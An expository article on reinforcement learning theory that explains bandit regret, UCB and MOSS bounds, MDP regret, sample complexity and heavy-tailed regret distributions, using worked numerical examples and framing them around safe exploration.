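# Regret Minimization and Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Theory

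## Learning by trial and error: the basic setting

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn, by trial and error, which actions earn the most reward. The agent may be a program that picks the content of a web page, a robot, or a rule for assigning patients to treatments. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it uses the record of past actions and rewards to choose again, without being told which action is right. Researchers in reinforcement learning theory try to prove how fast such agents learn and how much reward they lose while learning, given stated assumptions about the world. Safe exploration concerns the harm an agent can do while it is still learning which actions are harmful.

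### The bandit problem

The simplest setting is the bandit problem. A learner faces a fixed set of actions, called arms, each with an unknown average reward. In every round it picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. Its choice does not affect the conditions of later rounds. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, traces the term to a 1956 paper and lists the vocabularies different fields use for the same problem. Biostatisticians speak of treatments and patients, marketers of advertisements and impressions, and computer engineers of jobs and servers.

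Thompson (1933) studied this problem before it had its current name, in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, with medical treatments in mind. Suppose doctors have two rival treatments and only a few results for each. They could use both equally up to some point and then drop the one that did worse. Thompson proposed instead that the share of patients on each treatment should rise with the probability that it is the better one.

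His reasoning takes a few lines. Let $P$ be the probability, given the results so far, that treatment 1 is better, and let $f(P)$ be its share of new patients. The chance that the next patient gets treatment 1 when it is the worse one is $(1-P)\,f(P)$. The chance that the patient gets treatment 2 when that is the worse one is $P\,(1-f(P))$. The two risks are equal exactly when $f(P)=P$, and their sum is then $2P(1-P)$. At $P=0.9$ the total risk is 0.18, against 0.5 for an even split. (Thompson was loose at first about whether he meant a random assignment or just a proportion, as the statistician Don Berry remarks in an interview, *Celebrating 70* (2012).)

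Two years later, Thompson (1935) tested the idea in *On the Theory of Apportionment*, using a triangular tray cut from a cardboard lid and filled with ball bearings, some of them dulled in copper sulphate. He shuffled the balls and read off their order to choose a treatment with the right probability, then added a ball after each simulated patient. In four runs of 40 patients, with one treatment that always failed and another that failed half the time, the useless treatment went to 5, 9, 7 and 5 patients, compared with 20 under an even split. When the failure rates were three quarters and one half, the worse treatment went to 23 and 14 patients in two runs of 100 patients each.

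Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, reached the problem independently; Jacko thinks he did not know of Thompson's work. Robbins's list of applications includes seeds and manufacturing processes as well as treatments, and his working example is a pair of coins with unknown biases. A player gets a dollar for each head and nothing for tails, and wants the largest expected total from $n$ tosses. Robbins stressed that the player has "no terminal decision to make", meaning that only the money collected during the tosses counts and the player does not have to say at the end which coin was better.

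### Why a learner has to explore

At $P=0.9$, Thompson's rule carries a risk of 0.18 for the next patient, compared with 0.10 for a rule that gives everyone the treatment that looks better. The advantage of Thompson's rule is in what doctors learn for treating later patients.

Exploration means choosing an action for what it may reveal, and exploitation means choosing the action that looks best so far. A learner needs some of each. Suppose heads pays $1, coin A lands heads 80% of the time, and coin B lands heads 30% of the time. A greedy player tosses each coin once and then only exploits, always tossing the coin with the higher average so far. With probability 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, A starts with tails and B with heads. A's average is then zero and B's can never fall to zero, so the player never tosses A again. Compared with always tossing A, this loses an average of 50 cents a toss for as long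 as the game lasts. No later result can correct the mistake because B's tosses carry no information about A.

It also needs the right amount. Robbins fully analyzed one plausible rule, which is to stay with the same coin after heads and switch after tails. In the long run, this rule loses at most 17.2 cents a toss compared with always using the better coin, whereas picking a coin at random and sticking to it can lose 50. But the loss per toss does not keep shrinking as play continues. In the worst case, one coin never lands heads and the other does so about 59% of the time. Each tail on the better coin then sends the player back to the useless one, no matter how many tosses came before.

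His second rule does better. The player fixes in advance a sparse schedule of forced tosses for each coin, and on all other tosses uses the coin with the higher average. For example, the forced tosses could be numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, alternating between the coins, which makes 10 forced tosses in the first thousand and 20 in the first million. The player tosses both coins infinitely often, so both averages converge to their true values, while the fraction of tosses that are forced goes to zero. The average loss per toss therefore goes to zero whatever the two coins are.

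The drawback is that the player never stops trying the coin that looks worse. This costs only a few cents with coins, but with treatments it harms patients, and some actions might do more harm than any later success could make up for. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees still essentially depend on trying every possible behaviour. Much of the theory of safe exploration is an attempt to learn without trying them all.

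### When actions change the situation

In a bandit problem, the harm from a bad choice ends with the round. Most real decisions have longer-lasting consequences, and the standard model for them is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual five-part definition: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function with bounded values, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A bandit is an MDP with a single state. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything from the past that matters for the future.

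A small invented example can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A factory machine is either working or broken. When it works, the operator can run it gently, which earns a reward of 1 and keeps it working, or run it hard, which earns 2 but breaks it half the time. When it is broken, the only action is to repair it, which takes one step and gives a reward of −3.

A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. "Always run gently" is one policy for this machine and "always run hard" is another. The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect from a given starting state, with later rewards counted for less:

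$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots \mid s_0=s,\ \pi\,\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s$ the starting state and $r_t$ the reward at step $t$. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that discounting keeps the infinite sum finite when $\gamma$ is below 1. Discounting also expresses how much the future matters. With $\gamma=0.9$, a working machine run gently has value $1/(1-0.9)=10$, while one run hard has a value of about 4.5 because the repairs outweigh the gains. With $\gamma=0.2$, running it gently has value 1.25 and running it hard about 1.9. The two policies tie at $\gamma=0.5$, so the choice of discount factor determines whether it is better to run the machine hard and break it.

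The other way to keep the total finite is to count only a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. The best action can then depend on how many steps are left. With one step left, the operator should run the machine hard, because any repair would come after the last step that counts. With two steps left, the best plan is to run it gently and then hard. In many tasks the agent plays a fixed number of steps, called an episode, and then returns to a starting state, which is called a reset. Chess has resets, and so does a simulated robot that a programmer can stand up again after a fall. Resets are a strong assumption outside a laboratory, because they limit the damage from any mistake to the rest of its episode.

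### Planning and learning

The values of 10 and 4.5 were calculated from known transition probabilities and rewards. Anyone who knows these can compute the best policy without running the machine, which is called planning. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024) states the usual assumption in reinforcement learning, which is that the reward and transition functions are hidden and the agent has only samples, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and the reward. An operator who does not know how often hard running breaks the machine can find out by running it hard. In this example, a wrong guess leads to a repair. If the machine could not be repaired, the same experiment could end production permanently, and such traps change what any learner can achieve.

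A learner can turn learning back into planning by starting with a probability distribution over the unknown numbers. The record of results can then serve as the state, and each new result moves the learner to a new record with a probability it can calculate. Jacko models the two-treatment problem this way, with a state made of four counts, the successes and failures on each treatment. The best plan over these records explores exactly as much as is worthwhile, given the starting beliefs. The number of possible records grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of patients, and reaches about 4.6 million for 100 patients. Jacko shows that computers can solve much larger cases than researchers commonly believe, but the problem still has only two treatments and yes-or-no results. For unknown MDPs, Plaut and colleagues regard the calculation as intractable without strong assumptions. Theorists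 therefore mostly study simpler algorithms and prove bounds on how badly they can do.

### How to read a guarantee

A loss of $O(\sqrt{n})$ after $n$ rounds means that, for some constant $C$ that the notation hides, the loss stays below $C\sqrt{n}$ once $n$ is large enough. A loss of $o(n)$ is a weaker guarantee, meaning that the loss divided by $n$ goes to zero. These growth rates differ greatly: after a million rounds, $\sqrt{n}$ is 1,000 and $\log n$ is about 14. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, say that an agent is failing to learn unless its regret (the reward it gave up by not using the best arm throughout) is $o(n)$, and that good agents reach $O(\sqrt{n})$ or $O(\log n)$.

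The constant matters too. If the loss in each round is at most 1, a bound of $5{,}000\sqrt{n}$ is uninformative for the first 25 million rounds, because until then it exceeds $n$, the largest possible total loss. The growth rate describes the long run, but exploration tends to do its damage early, when the agent knows least.

Most guarantees also come with a probability attached. Rewards are random, and an unlucky run of them can mislead any learner, so a theorem typically promises its bound "with probability at least $1-\delta$", where the user picks a small $\delta$. The usual route to such a promise is a confidence interval around each arm's observed average. In one simple version that Wu and colleagues give, after $s$ trials of an arm the true average lies within

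$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(Ks^3/\delta)}{s}}$$

of the observed one, for all $K$ uncertain arms and all rounds at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. (The formula assumes that the noise in the rewards has tails no heavier than those of a standard bell curve.) With ten arms and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is about 0.62 after 100 trials and 0.08 after 10,000. If the true averages all lie between 0 and 1, a hundred trials of an arm have established very little by this standard. Wu and colleagues also give a tighter formula for practical use.

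A high-probability guarantee doesn't limit how bad the outcome can be in the runs where the bound fails. With $\delta=0.05$ and a thousand separate learners, as many as fifty may be expected to fall outside the bound. The guarantee also depends on the model's assumptions. If the rewards drift over time, or the noise is more extreme than the proof assumes, the 95% no longer applies. Some theorems bound the expected loss instead, but an average can hide a rare disaster. For example, a method that gains 1 in each of 999 runs and loses 500 in the thousandth still comes out ahead on average.

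### Doing well while learning

We can judge a learner by the policy it has found when learning ends, or by everything that happens during learning. A team that trains a robot in simulation can reasonably care only about the final policy, because crashes in the simulator just waste computing time and only the finished policy is used in the real world. Safe exploration concerns what happens during learning when it involves real patients, customers or roads.

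The two standards conflict even in Thompson's box. In one run, 14 of 100 patients received the worse treatment, compared with 50 under an even split. But a trial with a fixed split of 14 and 86 estimates the difference between those two treatments with nearly twice the variance of a trial with 50 on each side. Doctors who need a reliable answer for all future patients therefore have a reason to prefer the even split, and medicine has largely kept to it. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) describes a long resistance to bandit methods among the people who run trials. Robbins later worked on a compromise with Flehinger, Louis and others. Their paper, *Reducing the Number of Inferior Treatments in Clinical Trials* (1972), looked for rules that hold the chance of a wrong conclusion to a set level and, subject to that, give the inferior treatment to as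 few patients as possible. Technology companies were less reluctant and adopted Thompson's rule in the 2000s to allocate web traffic. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) argues that the case for the rule should be at least as strong when patients' health is at stake as when advertising revenue is.

Reward earned along the way is still a crude measure of safety. Wu and colleagues imagine a company that wants to find a better web page but must at every moment have earned at least 90% of what its present page would have brought in. A standard bandit algorithm that would do very well over five years may still bankrupt the company in the first month. When they surveyed reinforcement learning in 2016, they knew of no work that enforced such a limit during learning. Earlier authors had used limits to restrict which policies were acceptable, but an agent can break a limit many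 times while learning a policy that respects it.

We can therefore ask four separate questions about any guarantee for a learning agent. In the factory example, how much output did the operator lose while learning to run the machine? Did breakdowns stay within the owner's limit, both during and after learning? Could the operator repair the machine after a mistake? Was the recorded reward what the owner wanted, or did it count every unit produced, even though half were defective? A good answer to one question does not answer the others. In particular, the standard theory takes the reward as given, so a bound on lost reward holds even if that reward measures the wrong thing.

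## Regret and sample complexity: what the theory measures

Regret is the standard measure of the reward that a learner gives up while it is learning. To calculate it for a bandit problem, let $\Delta_i$ be the gap between the average reward of the best arm and that of arm $i$, and let $T_i(n)$ be the number of times the learner plays arm $i$ in $n$ rounds. Each play of arm $i$ costs $\Delta_i$ on average, so the total is

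$$\tilde R_n=\sum_i \Delta_i\,T_i(n).$$

Strictly speaking, this is the pseudo-regret. The regret is the reward the best arm would have given in those rounds minus the reward the learner collected, so it also includes the randomness in the rewards. The two have the same expected value, and most authors call both regret. Wu and colleagues use pseudo-regret for high-probability bounds because it reflects the risk of exploring but excludes the noise in the rewards.

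Suppose a company has two web pages and expects 10,000 visitors. Visitors click on page A 60% of the time and on page B 50% of the time, but the company doesn't know these rates. The gap between the pages is 0.1. Showing everyone page B gives a pseudo-regret of 1,000 clicks, and picking a page at random for each visitor gives about 500. Showing everyone page A gives a pseudo-regret of zero, although the number of clicks still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 49.

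### The UCB algorithm

Robbins's rule of 1952 forces a fixed schedule of tosses on every coin, however bad the coin looks. The upper confidence bound (UCB) method lets the results determine how much to explore. Its best-known version is UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002. Salomon and Audibert (2011), in *Robustness of Anytime Bandit Policies*, describe it as follows. The learner plays each arm once. In every later round $t$ it plays the arm with the highest index

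$$\hat\mu_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{s_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the observed average of arm $i$ and $s_i$ is the number of times the learner has played it. The second term, the bonus, is the half-width of a confidence interval, so the index is roughly the highest average that the arm could plausibly have. An arm can have the highest index because it has paid well or because the learner knows little about it. In the latter case, playing the arm shrinks its bonus. The bonus of a neglected arm grows slowly with $\log t$, so the learner eventually comes back to every arm.

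The argument for logarithmic regret is short. Suppose that all the confidence intervals are correct. The index of the best arm is then at least its true average $\mu^*$, and the index of a worse arm $i$ is at most its own true average plus twice its bonus. The learner plays arm $i$ only if that sum reaches $\mu^*$, meaning that twice the bonus is at least $\Delta_i$. This requires

$$s_i\le\frac{8\log n}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

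Each play of arm $i$ adds $\Delta_i$ to the regret, so the arm contributes at most about $8\log n/\Delta_i$. The confidence intervals sometimes fail, but the chance of a given failure in round $t$ falls as $1/t^4$, and all the failures together add only a constant to the expected regret.

For the two web pages, $\log n$ is 9.21, so this argument allows up to about 7,370 visitors to page B and a regret of 737. Published versions use rounder constants. Audibert and Bubeck's *Minimax policies for adversarial and stochastic bandits* gives a bound of $10\log n/\Delta$ for two arms, which comes to 921. Salomon and Audibert quote a bound with 12 in place of 10, which comes to 1,105, more than the company would lose by showing page B to everyone. UCB1's regret should be much lower than these bounds. The algorithm keeps the two indices roughly equal, and if we set them exactly equal in the last round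 and ignore the noise, page B gets about 880 visitors and the regret is about 88. The theorem gives the correct growth rate, but its bound is too loose to be of much use to the company for an experiment of this size.

### The least a learner can lose

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no reasonable algorithm can do better than logarithmic regret. The word "reasonable" needs a definition, because a rule that always shows page A has no regret at all when page A happens to be better. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, give the usual one. An algorithm is consistent if, for every combination of arms it is designed for, the expected number of plays of each worse arm grows more slowly than any power of $n$. Every consistent algorithm then satisfies

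$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}[T_i(n)]}{\log n}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\mathrm{KL}(\mu_i,\mu^*)}$$

for each worse arm $i$ (they state the result for standard one-parameter families of rewards). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly results from an arm with average $\mu_i$ rule out the possibility that its average is $\mu^*$. For yes-or-no rewards it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)=p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

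With averages of 0.5 and 0.6, the KL divergence is 0.0204, so the bound is about $49\log n$ plays of page B. For 10,000 visitors, that is 451 visitors to page B and a regret of 45. The theorem concerns the limit of large $n$, so these figures are only a guide.

The reason for the bound also explains a weakness of the algorithms that attain it. Suppose a learner gives up on page B after $m$ disappointing visitors. If B's true click rate had been just above 0.6, the same results could still have occurred, but their probability would have been multiplied by roughly $e^{-0.0204m}$, which is 1.7% for $m=200$. A learner that stops showing B after 200 visitors would therefore drop the better page about 1.7% of the time in that case, and its loss would then grow in proportion to $n$. To keep the expected loss low in both cases, it has to reduce the chance of this mistake to around $1/n$, which takes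 $\log n/0.0204$ visitors. It must show B to that many visitors even when B is worse, because it cannot know in advance which case it is in.

The same calculation applies to an obviously bad arm. If the best arm succeeds 95% of the time and another succeeds 5% of the time, the divergence is 2.65. The bound on plays of the bad arm grows slowly but without limit, from three or four in 10,000 rounds to five in a million and eight in a billion.

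### The worst case

A bound with $\Delta$ in the denominator becomes useless when the gap is tiny, even though choosing an arm almost as good as the best adds almost no regret. For $K$ arms and $n$ rounds, the hardest gap is of order $\sqrt{K/n}$, because a much larger gap would be detected sooner and a much smaller one would add less regret per mistake. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, the hardest gap is about 0.014.

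The minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret that any algorithm can achieve, and it grows as $\sqrt{nK}$. Auer and colleagues had shown that no algorithm can guarantee less than $\sqrt{nK}/20$ for rewards between 0 and 1, but the guarantee for UCB1 was $\sqrt{nK\log n}$ up to a constant. Audibert and Bubeck removed the extra logarithm. Their algorithm, MOSS, replaces the bonus with

$$\sqrt{\frac{\max\{\log(n/(Ks)),\,0\}}{s}},$$

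so that an arm with more than $n/K$ plays gets no bonus at all and has to compete on its average alone. They proved a bound of $49\sqrt{nK}$ and remark that careful tuning brings the constant down to 5.7. With a different algorithm they obtained the same growth rate even when an adversary chooses the rewards.

For two arms and 10,000 rounds, the lower bound is about 7 and the tuned upper bound is about 806. Both grow as $\sqrt{nK}$, so they match only up to a constant factor. The algorithm with the best worst-case bound is also not necessarily the best choice for a given problem. The gap-dependent bound for MOSS has an extra factor of $K$, and Audibert and Bubeck expect UCB1 to outperform MOSS when the gaps are fixed and $n$ is very large.

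### Regret in Markov decision processes

In an MDP, a bad action also moves the agent to another state, so the regret it causes includes the reward lost on the way back. When there are no episodes, theorists usually define regret as $T$ times the best achievable long-run average reward, minus the reward collected in $T$ steps.

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) applied the logic of UCB to this setting in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, UCRL2, keeps confidence intervals for the reward and next-state probabilities of every action in every state. It searches all the MDPs that fit these intervals for the one with the highest achievable average reward, and follows the best policy for that MDP. It repeats this calculation whenever its number of visits to some state–action pair has doubled. The agent behaves optimally if the optimistic model is right, and otherwise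 collects data that correct the model.

With $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

$$34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\log(T/\delta)}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. $D$ is the diameter, the expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another by the fastest policy, for the worst pair of states. (A finite diameter means that the agent can undo any error.) In the factory example from the previous section, breaking the machine by running it hard takes two steps on average and repairing it takes one, so the diameter is 2. Even with two states, two actions and $\delta=0.05$, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss for roughly the first 600,000 steps.

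Jaksch and colleagues also proved a lower bound of $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$, which left a gap of order $\sqrt{DS}$, ignoring logarithms. Boone and Zhang (2024) closed this gap with a practical algorithm in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*. They replaced the diameter with the span, the greatest long-run advantage that one starting state has over another under the best policy. The span is never larger than the diameter in this setting, and it can be far smaller, because a state may be hard to reach but make little difference to the reward.

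In tasks with episodes of $H$ steps, each reset ends the consequences of earlier errors. Regret is the sum over episodes of the gap between the best policy's value and that of the policy the learner used. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) analyzes the UCBVI algorithm. Before each episode, UCBVI estimates the transition probabilities from counts of observed transitions and plans backwards from the last step, adding a bonus to the value of actions it has rarely tried. A first version bases the bonus on the full range of possible future reward. A sharper version uses the estimated variance of that reward, which is usually much smaller. The sharper version's regret over $T$ total steps is of order $\sqrt{HSAT}$ once $T$ is large, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

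"Large" can be very large. The condition is $T\ge H^3S^3A$, so with 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps per episode the optimal rate sets in after 80 billion steps. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) removed this waiting period, known as the burn-in. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contains matching bounds, up to logarithms, for every number of episodes from the first onwards. As *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the result, the regret over $K$ episodes is of order

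$$\min\{\sqrt{SAH^3K},\;HK\}.$$

Authors write this rate in several ways. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* gives $\sqrt{HSAT}$, where $T$ counts steps. Since $T=HK$, this is smaller than the formula above by a factor of $\sqrt H$, because the formula above allows the transition probabilities to differ at each step of the episode, which gives the learner $H$ times as many unknowns. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) also gives $\sqrt{HSAT}$, but there $T$ counts episodes and the rewards in each episode sum to at most 1. Multiplying by $H$ recovers the formula above.

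The term $HK$ is the largest possible loss. In the example with 100 states, $HK$ remains the smaller of the two terms for the first 20,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Because the bounds match, a better algorithm can't shorten that period much in the worst case without additional assumptions or prior knowledge.

As of 2026, the main progress is on problems that are easier than the worst case. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) reviews bounds that depend on how random the environment is, including 2025 results that also depend on the size of the gaps and 2026 results for tasks without a fixed horizon. In a fully deterministic environment, such bounds can be nearly constant however long the agent runs. *Settling the Sample Complexity* lists two questions about the worst case that remain open: whether an algorithm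 that doesn't store a model of the environment can reach the optimal rate without a burn-in, and whether any algorithm can avoid the burn-in when rewards are discounted or when the transition probabilities are the same at every step.

### Sample complexity

Sample complexity is the number of samples or episodes a learner needs to find a good policy. Under the usual standard, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, the policy's value must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$. For episodic MDPs, *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* gives the optimal number of episodes as $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. With $S=100$ states, $A=10$ actions and $H=20$ steps per episode, getting within $\varepsilon=1$ of the best total reward, where the maximum is 20, takes on the order of 8 million episodes.

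We can derive this number from the regret bound. Suppose the learner runs for $K$ episodes and then picks one of its $K$ policies at random. The expected shortfall of that policy is the total regret divided by $K$, or $\sqrt{SAH^3/K}$, which falls to $\varepsilon$ when $K=SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$. Low regret therefore yields a good final policy. A PAC guarantee does not imply low regret, because it places no limit on how badly the learner performs before it returns its answer.

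In some versions of the problem, bad behaviour during learning does no harm. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) concerns a learner with a simulator that can sample any action in any state. The learner needs only the optimal number of samples and, unlike earlier methods, doesn't have to know the span in advance. Other work separates exploration from the reward altogether. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* quotes a bound by Ridel and Cohen for a learner that needs near-optimal policies for $M$ different rewards in the same environment. Apart from a burn-in term, the sample complexity is the same $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ multiplied by a power of $\log M$. Such a learner can prepare for many tasks with few extra samples, but it cannot use any particular reward to avoid harmful behaviour while exploring.

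Kakade (2003) proposed a measure that does count errors during learning, in his thesis *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*. Let $V^{\mathcal A_t}(s_t)$ be the value that the learner will obtain from its state at step $t$ if it carries on with its algorithm. The sample complexity of exploration is the number of steps at which

$$V^{\mathcal A_t}(s_t)<V^*(s_t)-\varepsilon,$$

where $V^*$ is the value of the best policy. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, call an algorithm PAC-MDP if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, this number stays below a polynomial in $S$, $A$, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$. The errors can come at any time, and the learner need not know when it has made the last one.

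This count differs from regret in three ways. It ignores losses below $\varepsilon$, so a learner that always falls short by $0.9\varepsilon$ makes no errors, while its regret grows forever. It counts all errors above $\varepsilon$ equally. It also requires the errors to stop, and UCB1 never stops making them on the two web pages because it keeps returning to page B at a logarithmic rate. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) combines the two measures in a guarantee that limits the number of errors of every size at once.

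Kakade's measure compares the learner with the best policy *from the learner's current state*, which matters for safety. Suppose the operator breaks the factory machine and it cannot be repaired. Every policy is now equally worthless, so the operator is behaving optimally and the count stops rising. Regret relative to an operator who had kept the machine running would continue to grow at every step.

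### What adding up losses leaves out

Regret is a sum, so a hundred losses of 1 count the same as a thousand losses of 0.1. The difference doesn't matter if the losses are missed clicks, but if the reward represents a patient's health, the larger losses may be deaths and the smaller ones headaches. A designer can give deaths a larger penalty, but avoiding enough headaches can still offset a death in the sum.

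Sublinear regret allows many serious errors. An agent that makes $\sqrt T$ errors of size 1 in $T$ steps attains the optimal growth rate, but it makes 1,000 errors in a million steps and 10,000 in a hundred million. Its average regret falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 between those two points. Ruling out even one such error requires total regret below 1, which is the aim of work on subconstant regret.

Making the penalty larger does not solve the problem, because the theorems assume that rewards lie in a fixed range. Suppose an accident is a thousand times worse than the difference between a good and a bad ordinary day. To fit everything between 0 and 1, the designer can give an accident a reward of 0 and place ordinary days between 0.999 and 1. The tuned bound for MOSS with two arms over 10,000 rounds is still 806, which now equals the regret from about 806 accidents. Differences between ordinary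 days add up to at most 10 over the same rounds. MOSS may well do much better, particularly if one arm causes accidents often enough to detect quickly, but the worst-case theorem does not guarantee it.

### Rare runs with enormous regret

An algorithm with low expected regret can still have a small chance of enormous regret. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvari (2009), in *Exploration-exploitation tradeoff using variance estimates in multi-armed bandits*, showed that for almost all bandit problems, the regret of UCB algorithms concentrates around its expected value only at a polynomial rate, so the chance of a much larger regret does not shrink exponentially. They warned that these algorithms might not suit "a risk-averse decision maker".

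Salomon and Audibert give an example with two arms. The safe arm always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 1 or 0, with an average of either 1/4 or 3/4, and the learner is told all this except which average is the true one. If the average is 3/4 but the first few plays give 0, the learner will probably switch to the safe arm, whose constant reward provides no evidence of the mistake. They prove that even here no algorithm that runs without being given $n$ can keep its regret to order $\log n$ with probability $1-1/n$ for every $n$. An algorithm given $n$ can do so by exploring more at the start. Being told the average reward of the best arm also helps, because an average of 3/4 rules out the safe arm.

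Fan and Glynn made the connection with optimality precise. They call an algorithm optimized if it attains the Lai–Robbins bound exactly, as Thompson's rule and a refined version of UCB called KL-UCB do. For many common kinds of reward, including normally distributed ones, every optimized algorithm has

$$\mathbb P(\text{regret}>x)\approx\frac1x$$

over a wide range of $x$, up to a constant fraction of $n$. (The sign means that the exponent is right, while constants and slowly growing factors may differ.) After a million rounds, the chance that the learner has spent most of them on the wrong arm is on the order of one in a million.

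This follows from the argument for the lower bound. An optimized algorithm collects just enough evidence to reduce the chance of dropping the best arm to about $1/n$. A mistake that has probability $1/n$ and adds $0.1n$ to the regret contributes only 0.1 to the expected regret, so tuning for expected regret gives no reason to reduce that probability further.

Very large regret typically starts with unusually low rewards from the best arm. About $\log n$ of them early on can be enough, because the learner then plays that arm too rarely to correct its estimate. A bad arm would need unusually high rewards over a constant fraction of all $n$ rounds to look good throughout, since every play brings new evidence. Fan and Glynn confirmed this by proving that, in runs with very large regret, the observed averages of the worse arms are close to their true values.

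The tail's heaviness depends on the rewards. For yes-or-no rewards with averages of 0.6 and 0.5, Fan and Glynn's formula for KL-UCB gives an exponent of $\log 0.4/\log 0.5$, or 1.32. If we set the unknown constant to 1, the chance that page B gets most of the 10,000 visitors is about 1 in 190,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 for an exponent of 1. With averages of 0.51 and 0.5, the exponent falls to 1.03. In *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, Panda and Agrawal (2026) extended the analysis to much broader classes of reward. They found that two commonly studied classes, rewards in a fixed range and rewards with a limit on their extreme values, do not meet the condition behind the $1/x$ law. For rewards with finitely many possible values, their upper bound on the tail matches Fan and Glynn's lower bound exactly.

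Wrong assumptions make the problem worse. If the rewards of the best arm are normally distributed but vary more than the designer assumed, the *expected* regret of KL-UCB can grow as a power of $n$, with an exponent that approaches 1 as the error in the variance increases. Correlation between successive rewards has a similar effect. Fan and Glynn propose more exploration as a remedy. If the learner multiplies its exploration by $1+b$, the chance of a regret above $x$ falls to about $x^{-(1+b)}$. Doubling the exploration would turn a chance of one in a million into one in a trillion, but would also roughly double the expected regret.

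### The price of lighter tails

In *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022) call an algorithm light-tailed if the probability of regret proportional to $n$ falls exponentially in some power of $n$. They proved that no algorithm can be light-tailed if it is consistent, meaning that it does very well on every fixed problem, as UCB1 and Thompson's rule do. However, a light-tailed algorithm can still achieve the optimal *worst-case* regret of order $\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors.

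Their design changes only the bonus, which after $s$ plays of an arm is proportional to $\sqrt{n\log n}/s$ instead of the standard $\sqrt{\log n/s}$. The new bonus is wider by a factor of $\sqrt{n/s}$, which is large at first and shrinks as the plays accumulate, so a few bad results can't make the learner abandon an arm. With two arms, the learner keeps trying both for a number of rounds of order $\sqrt n$, whatever it observes. The probability of regret proportional to $n$ then falls as $e^{-c\sqrt n}$ for some constant $c$, and they proved that no algorithm with the optimal worst-case regret can improve on the $\sqrt n$ in the exponent. The rate also holds when the assumption about the noise is wrong.

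These are again statements about large $n$. With the gap of 0.1 from the web pages and a tuning constant of 4, their explicit bound on the chance of losing half the maximum is above 1 for 10,000 visitors, so it is uninformative. The bound is about 1 in 90,000 for a million visitors and below $10^{-60}$ for ten million. Under Fan and Glynn's $1/x$ law, going from one million to ten million visitors would reduce the chance only by a factor of ten.

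Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, quantified the trade-off between low expected regret and a low chance of large regret. If the expected regret on each fixed problem is allowed to grow as $n^\beta$, the chance of a large regret can fall as fast as $e^{-n^\beta}$, up to constants and logarithms in the exponent, provided the algorithm knows $n$ in advance. If it doesn't, the chance of a regret above $x$ can only fall as $e^{-x^\beta}$, a weaker guarantee for all but the very largest regrets. When $n$ is a million and $\beta=1/4$, $n^\beta$ is about 32 and $\log n$ is about 14, so a modest increase in expected regret can greatly reduce the chance of a large regret in the long run.

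This protection requires the learner to use the worse arm more often. If we widen UCB1's bonus by the factor $\sqrt{n/s}$ in the web-page example and again set the two indices equal at the end, page B gets about 2,700 visitors instead of 880, and the regret rises from 88 to 270. This tradeoff is sensible for a company that mainly fears getting stuck with the wrong page. If the two arms are treatments and the worse one injures people, the same change makes a lasting mistake less likely by giving more patients the harmful treatment in every ordinary run.

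## Recoverable errors: the assumption beneath the bounds

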